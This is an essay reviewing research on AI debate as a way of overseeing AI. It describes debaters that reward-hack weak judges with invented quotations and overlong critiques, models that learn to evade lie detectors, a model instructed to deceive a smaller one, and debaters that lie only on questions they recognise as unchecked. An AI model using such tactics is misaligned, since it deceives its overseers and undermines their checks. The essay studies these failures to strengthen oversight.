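Debate seems to help people more on questions where they start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of such people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The AI judges may have had an advantage because language models are trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19.

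Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for this reason. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Both wrote at the same time, so neither could respond to what the other wrote in the same turn. Each human judge read only one debate and chose between the two statements before and after reading it.

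Debate raised the share of judges who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected a bias, but the true side still lost more than two debates in five. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 judges out of 92, and with so few judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin flip.

That is far below the 84% in the debates by Michael and colleagues, but the experiments differed in more than the use of verified quotations. In 91% of those earlier debates, the judge started almost undecided, between 45% and 55%. Those judges also had practice and could question the debaters. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many people who began with the wrong general belief, and those people could only read a finished transcript.

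Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to a related question. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say that the benefit transfers, but their statistical test gave a *p*-value of 1.0, so the result doesn't really support this.

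Debate had no consistent effect on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were similar, lone dissenters gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. On diverse panels, lone dissenters gave up wrong answers more often. Judges with the same weaknesses may therefore find the same falsehood convincing, and discussing it doesn't necessarily help.

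### Training against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. Such training can find weaknesses in the judge that an ordinary debater would never think of exploiting. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, tested this kind of training on difficult maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play two roles, a solver that proposes a solution and a critic that attacks it. A weaker AI model read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

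They first trained a solver to persuade the judge, without any critic. Its reward kept rising, but after an early peak, further training made its answers less accurate and the judge's verdicts less and less related to the truth. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks falsely attributed to the judge or another player.

Adding a critic largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because people without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

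However, the debates worked only because the critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players.

These early runs look much like the universal-defeater case. Suppose that two-thirds of the solutions were correct, roughly the accuracy at the start of the main runs, and that the critic won on 95% of the problems. Even if every surviving solution was correct, the judge would have rejected more than 92% of the correct ones. The critic could beat this judge just by arguing at length, without a clever mathematical deception for each solution.

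With limits of 50 to 150 words, the critic's false objections mostly failed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

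A weaker judge was much easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have checked the solution, but it often believed the critic anyway. In the story debates, the software had done this checking for the judge.

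Giving the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge considerably. The solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal, though the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, an extra round made no difference, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when they rewarded it for that alone, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. So a debater may recognise a bad argument and still lack a defeater that convinces the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

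They compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems. The solver also became more accurate there, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued. In the longer version of that debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

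A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver needs only a difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. If correct solutions win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, the solver still does better by being correct. Training could therefore work despite a high rate of false defeaters, as long as wrong solutions lose even more often. The judge's verdict would still be a poor guide to whether a particular solution was right.

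### How far a persuader can move people

Human judges might resist the long attacks that fooled the AI judge, or they might have weaknesses of their own. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much one persuader could change people's views on British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Some chatted with an AI system and others with a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

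The AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

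The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

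The study didn't test debate as a way of finding the truth, because each listener heard only one persuader and policy positions can't be marked right or wrong. An opponent might have pointed out many of the false claims. But the results suggest that human judges, like the AI judge, are swayed by sheer quantity, so it would make sense to limit the length of debates before people too. Kenton and colleagues warn, however, that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

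The results also bear on Demski's worry that for any claim, however good the argument for it, some text could turn a person against it. People in this study could be persuaded only to a limited extent. More than half of those who started out opposed didn't change sides, and five to ten months later, the effect among people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the researchers used general-purpose models prompted to provide information. They didn't train the models on how these listeners reacted, as debate training would, so a trained persuader could well be more effective.

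### What a stronger attacker might find

The successful experiments show that the universal-defeater case doesn't yet hold in debates about hidden stories, or in maths debates with short critiques. If every true answer had a false defeater that the debaters could readily find and the judge would accept to the end, honest debaters could not have won 84% of the time. But this result applies only to the debaters who took part, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on one too early.

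All of these experiments could easily miss a rare false defeater. If one in every 10,000 objections a debater might write would permanently turn the judge against a true claim, a debater who tries 16 objections has a 0.16% chance of finding one. A debater who can test 50,000 against a copy of the judge has a more than 99% chance. An experiment with the first debater would therefore make the claim look safe, even though the second could almost certainly defeat it.

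The rising accuracy found by Khan and by Arnesen doesn't rule this out. Both groups strengthened the honest and dishonest sides together, but only over a limited range and in debates where the judge could rely on genuine quotations. The trend could continue, level off or reverse once the dishonest side learned something new about the judge. A change in the rules can also alter the outcome suddenly. In the maths experiments, removing a word limit was enough for the critic to win almost every time.

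To find out how far the truth's advantage extends, researchers could reward attacks on true claims, as suggested earlier for lone critics, but in complete debates:

1. Researchers collect true and false claims that the judge can't settle alone. Computer-checked proofs and questions about hidden documents would both work.
2. They train an attacker to make the judge reject the true claims, and another to make the judge reject the false ones. Both get the same amount of training and the same word limit.
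3. They train a defender against each attacker, so that an attack doesn't succeed merely because the defender has never seen it before.
4. They run every debate twice, swapping who speaks first and who speaks last.
5. They repeat the whole process with ten times as much training, then a hundred times, and show the most successful attacks to new judges.

The main result would be how often the judge rejects true and false claims at each level of training. If the judge rejects more and more true claims until it rejects them as often as false ones, the debate is approaching Shah's worst case. If the judge stops rejecting true claims but keeps rejecting false ones, the attacker may be unable to defeat some good arguments.

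Swapping the speaking order would help to show whether an attack succeeds only because the defender has no time to answer, as may have happened with the final-turn reversals in the concurrent maths experiment. An attack that still works when the defender has the last word is a much more serious false defeater. The new judges would show whether an attack also persuades people or only exploits a quirk of one AI model.

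Researchers have already tried part of this. In one experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, they strengthened the critic's attacks by selecting the most damaging of several critiques instead of by training. Adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate, but strengthening it in this way changed little. The strongest critics chose from only about ten critiques, so the experiment couldn't have found the one-in-10,000 objection.

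The full test could show how much more effort an attacker needs to find each new false defeater. If an attacker with a hundred times more training defeated hardly any more true claims, a judge would have good reason to trust claims that survived attackers of about that strength, on that kind of question. But even the full test couldn't prove that a true claim has no false defeater, because a later attacker might search further.

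## Information from outside the debate

The attacker test requires researchers who already know which claims are true. They could also use that knowledge in training, and Shah made an exception for this. Debate may not need undefeated arguments if the AI systems can learn which arguments are good by some method outside the debate.

Using information from outside the debate breaks the symmetry that the earlier proof relies on to show that a judge can do no better than a coin flip. If a check on the truth decides even a few debates, lying and telling the truth no longer earn the same reward. The information could come from a fact that the judge looks up, a question whose answer the researchers know, a mechanical test, or a sign of lying inside the model.

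### Facts the judge can look up

In Kovařík and Carey's general model of debate, the judge runs one experiment after the arguments end, and the result helps determine the scores. For example, if the debaters disagree about where to have dinner, the judge might compare the two restaurants' menus.

A single check is more useful to a judge when an opponent can point out what to check. Suppose Bob makes 20 statements about Bali and one is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 5% chance of catching it, but if Bob's opponent, Alice, knows which one is false and points to it, the judge catches it every time. The software that verified quotations in the story debates also made false statements pointless. In the economists' models, evidence that nobody can fake has the same effect.

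However, a true statement such as Alice's passport objection can pass the check and still be a false defeater. Kovařík and Carey also mention experiments with dangerous side effects, some of which could bypass the debate and set the scores directly. For instance, a judge who runs a debater's program to test it might give the program a chance to change the result.

### Questions with known answers

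Researchers can include questions whose answers they already know and see which side wins. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes such a test with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer and instructions to argue for a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not told about the deception and decided whether to accept Sonnet's argument.

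Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When the researchers also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs, or 9.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance. Sonnet followed fixed instructions in both cases, and a persuader trained against Haiku might do much better.

Knowing the correct answer also doesn't show which arguments are good. Kenton and colleagues point out that their answer checker grades only the final answer, so a solution with flawed reasoning can earn full marks if its answer is correct. Training on known answers could therefore produce debaters that choose correct answers and defend them with whatever arguments persuade the judge.

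### Code tests and formal proofs

A mechanical check doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance. For example, a judge can run a program to see whether it fails in the way a critic claims.

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used such checks to grade judges, not to settle debates. The researchers ran tests on answers to 976 programming problems and compared answers to 120 visual puzzles with the exact solutions. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often than under consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often. Nobody could have established from the judges' reactions alone that these critics were defeating more bad answers but not many more good ones.

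Tests can miss bugs, though. The researchers used a version of the programming problems with new tests, because the original tests let more wrong programs through. A formal proof is harder to fault, since a computer checks every step, but somebody has to translate the question into formal language first. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a bridge is safe. A proof that it can carry a certain load doesn't settle the question if the formal statement leaves out the wind. The debaters can argue about that omission in ordinary language, where they can still raise false defeaters.

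### Signs of lying inside the model

Researchers can also train a simple classifier to recognise lying from a neural network's internal activity. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether using such a detector in training makes a model honest or teaches it to hide its lies.

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, an executive asks an entertainment app's AI whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply says that everything is normal. They trained the lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

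If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

Lying earns less on average than the 1 point for honesty once *d*, the share of lies caught, is above one third. Even the weakest setting caught about 35% of the lies in the data, so a model that kept telling ordinary lies would have scored slightly better by being honest.

Some of the trained models nevertheless lied more than 85% of the time, because they learned to evade the detector. Their training method let them try out new replies. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of replies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The first method could also produce honest models if the detector was accurate enough or the training strongly discouraged the model from moving away from its original behaviour.

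Debaters in self-play constantly try new arguments, so the less encouraging result seems more relevant to them. A lie detector also can't catch a debater that believes its own false claims.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski worries that a penalty for lying could stall zero-sum training, which often needs one debater to lie. For example, a critic might average 0.1 points by attacking correct solutions and 0 by conceding. If researchers deduct 0.5 points for each detected lie and the detector catches half of them, attacking averages −0.15. The critic then concedes, and the solver gets no practice at answering false objections.

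Demski's own scoring rule and Shah's simultaneous answers were two ways to let both sides be honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers another, in which the critic chooses whether to agree with the proposed answer and both debaters can win. A lie penalty would fit that protocol much better, but the solver would still need some source of practice against dishonest critics.

### How many debates need a check

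Suppose an honest debater repeatedly faces a liar. A reliable check settles a share *q* of their debates, and the honest debater wins all of those. The judge decides the others, and the liar wins them with probability 0.5 + *m*, where *m* is the liar's advantage with this judge. The honest debater's overall chance of winning is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(0.5 − *m*).

This is above one half when *q*(0.5 + *m*) is greater than *m*, which gives the condition

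*q* > 2*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

| Liar's chance of winning without a check | *m* | Share of debates that need a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Any share above zero |
| 55% | 0.05 | More than 9% |
| 60% | 0.1 | More than 17% |
| 75% | 0.25 | More than 33% |
| 90% | 0.4 | More than 44% |
| 100% | 0.5 | More than 50% |

If false defeaters make the debaters evenly matched, any outside check, however rare, gives the honest debater an advantage. But that advantage may be too small to detect in training. With one check in every 1,000 debates, the honest debater wins 50.05% of the time, and it would take nearly four million debates to distinguish that from chance.

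The check can make mistakes, but the less accurate it is, the more debates it has to settle. If it favours the honest debater with probability *c*, the condition becomes *q* > *m*/(*c* − 0.5 + *m*). When *m* is 0.1, a check that is right 90% of the time has to settle more than 20% of debates, and one that is right 60% of the time has to settle more than half.

Researchers could use fewer checks by making checked debates worth more. Suppose the winner of an ordinary debate gets +1 and the loser gets −1, and a debate with a check is worth *W* times as much. The honest debater then has a positive expected score when *q* > 2*m*/(*W* + 2*m*). If *W* is 10 and *m* is 0.1, about 2% of debates need a check, instead of 17%. The game is still zero-sum, but rare, large rewards would make training less stable.

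These thresholds concern the debaters' incentives, not the judge's accuracy. With *m* at 0.1 and checks on 20% of debates, the honest debater wins 52% overall, but the liar still wins 60% of the unchecked debates. The checks make verdicts in unchecked debates more accurate only if the small overall advantage for honesty leads training to make debaters honest on every question, checked or not.

### Training with known answers

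The best-known experiments on training a judge with known answers are the prover-verifier games of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to primary-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
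2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers. A verifier with about 1% of the prover's computing power withstood all these attacks after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps they tried. A verifier with 0.1% remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Demski had hoped that convincing lies would be hard to find, and outside information made them harder to find in this experiment.

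The benefit partly carried over to people. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work as its training went on. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, whose mistakes grew subtler. That last result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. A prover trained only to get the right answer eventually wrote solutions that people could barely follow.

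The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they hadn't tuned every setting. Their guess matters for plans to have each generation of AI judge the next.

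When trained to write clear solutions, the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. They trained a solver to find correct answers, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% were right after rewriting. A single prover trained by a method similar to the older one got 22.3% right.

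Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Still, the division of labour makes sense for debate, because finding the truth and persuading a judge of it are different skills.

In both experiments, the verifier read one solution at a time and no opponent replied, so neither was a debate. They show that known answers can train a judge to resist false arguments, but they don't show that an opponent helps. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes a more direct way to train a general-purpose judge. The judge considers what the user wanted and the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, then chooses one, and training rewards the choice if it matches a label. The label counts as outside information only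 if it is more reliable than the judge. If it only records which reply someone preferred, training could teach the judge to accept a false defeater that persuades that person.

### From checkable questions to the rest

Training on known answers helps with immigration policy only if the debaters or the judge learn something general from it. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on many kinds of checkable problem would make arguments clearer elsewhere, but they used a single set of maths problems and didn't test whether it did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls transfer to fuzzier subjects a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues consider such transfer the most critical question their work leaves open.

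In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training on only a fifth of the maths problems. The model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while the model that learned from an AI judge's verdicts kept much more of its reward. The researchers conclude that convincing and exploiting a judge generalises more easily than doing correct mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

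They warn that even a few questions on which a model can exploit the judge might have an outsized effect. That would undermine the checking threshold, which assumes that every debate pushes the debaters equally hard towards honesty or lying. If 80% of debates have checks, what the debaters learn from those may apply mainly to similar questions, while a trick they discover in the other 20% could work almost everywhere the judge decides.

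*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced half of a model's maths training questions with open-ended chat requests and used one AI reward model to score both. By ordinary measures, the trained model kept its gains in maths and made most of the possible gains in chat. This doesn't show that checking a model's maths makes its chat more truthful, because the reward model scored the maths too and the model was also trained on chat.

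A less successful attempt appears in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages. When the developers trained the model against an AI judge, it often copied the original text instead of writing in English, and the share of its English outputs in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. Sending 30% of the questions to an automatic verifier and the other 70% to the judge also failed. The developers left the judge-based training out of the released model.

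The mixture of questions researchers choose may not be the one the model learns from. Training often discards questions on which every attempt gets the same score, since the model can't learn from these what to change, and pass-or-fail checks produce many such ties. Suppose researchers start with 300 questions with checks and 700 without. If filtering removes 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, 60 questions with checks and 630 without remain. The share with checks falls from 30% to 9%, which is too low to favor honesty if the liar has a 60% chance of winning on questions without checks.

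When a subject offers no reliable way to check answers, a model can drift far from good answers before anyone notices. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained with ordinary AI judges on questions whose answers can't be checked mechanically. The models' scores from the training judge kept rising while those from a separate, more trusted judge began to fall.

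### If the truth can be checked, why debate?

One objection to this solution is that it makes debate unnecessary. Researchers who can check an answer could reward the AI for being right without holding a debate. Kenton and colleagues agree that anyone with correct answers would train on them, and in their experiments training on correct answers worked better than debate.

The best reply is that checks may be too expensive to use on every question, but a few could show how far to trust a judge on many others. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar method for scoring qualities such as how engaging an explanation is. The researchers adjust an AI judge to match a small number of human ratings, then let it score many more outputs. Cundy and Gleave's detector also reduces the need for expensive labels, since it learns from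 about 3,250 examples and helps to label the other 62,000.

For debate, suppose checks on a sample of arguments show that critics defeat 90% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. As calculated earlier, a surviving argument is then four times as likely to be good as bad if the two kinds are equally common. Researchers can apply that figure to thousands of similar arguments without checking them. The sample doesn't have to be enormous. In the GPQA test, 198 runs were enough to estimate that the stronger deceiver succeeded roughly 6% to 14% of the time.

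However, calibration only measures how well the judge's verdicts already separate good arguments from bad ones. If critics defeat both kinds equally often, researchers can learn from the checks that the verdicts are worthless, but not which of the unchecked arguments are good. To improve the verdicts, they would have to use the checks in training and hope that the improvement carries over to unchecked arguments.

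The reply also fails if debaters can tell which questions have checks. Suppose 20% of questions have them, and a liar has a 60% chance of winning on the rest. A debater that recognises every question with a check can be honest on those and lie on the others. Against a fully honest opponent, it wins half of the debates with checks and 60% of the rest, or 58% overall. This strategy beats honesty unless the researchers check every question.

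A debater can avoid being deterred from lying even if it recognises only some of the questions that researchers can check. Suppose researchers check 30 out of 100 questions, and the debater recognises 18 of those 30. If it lies on the other 82 questions, only 12 of those lies are checked. That is under 15%, below the 17% needed to deter it, even though researchers check 30% of all questions. Real debaters would have plenty of clues, because questions with known answers tend to look like exam questions. For example, a request to prove a theorem looks very different from a request to compare two immigration policies.

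False defeaters may also work better on questions nobody can check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer, and the clear rules that make a maths problem checkable also help the judge to resist a bad objection. Suppose that when the judge decides, a liar wins 60% of debates on questions with known answers and 80% on other questions. Researchers who measured only the first figure might decide that checking 20% of debates was enough. On the other questions, the honest debater would then win only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of the time, and the researchers would need to check more than 37.5% of debates to raise that above half.

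Random audits could solve part of this problem. After all the debates had finished, the researchers would pick a few at random from the questions they care about and pay experts to investigate those for as long as necessary. The debaters couldn't know in advance which questions would be audited, and the sample would show how well false defeaters work on real questions. If the audited debates carried higher stakes, auditing a small share might be enough to make honesty the better strategy.

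However, audits only work on questions that someone can eventually settle. Given a month, an expert can find the bug in a program or the false step in a proof, but may still not know which immigration policy would do more good. If debaters can recognise the questions that no audit could settle, they can lie about those without risk.
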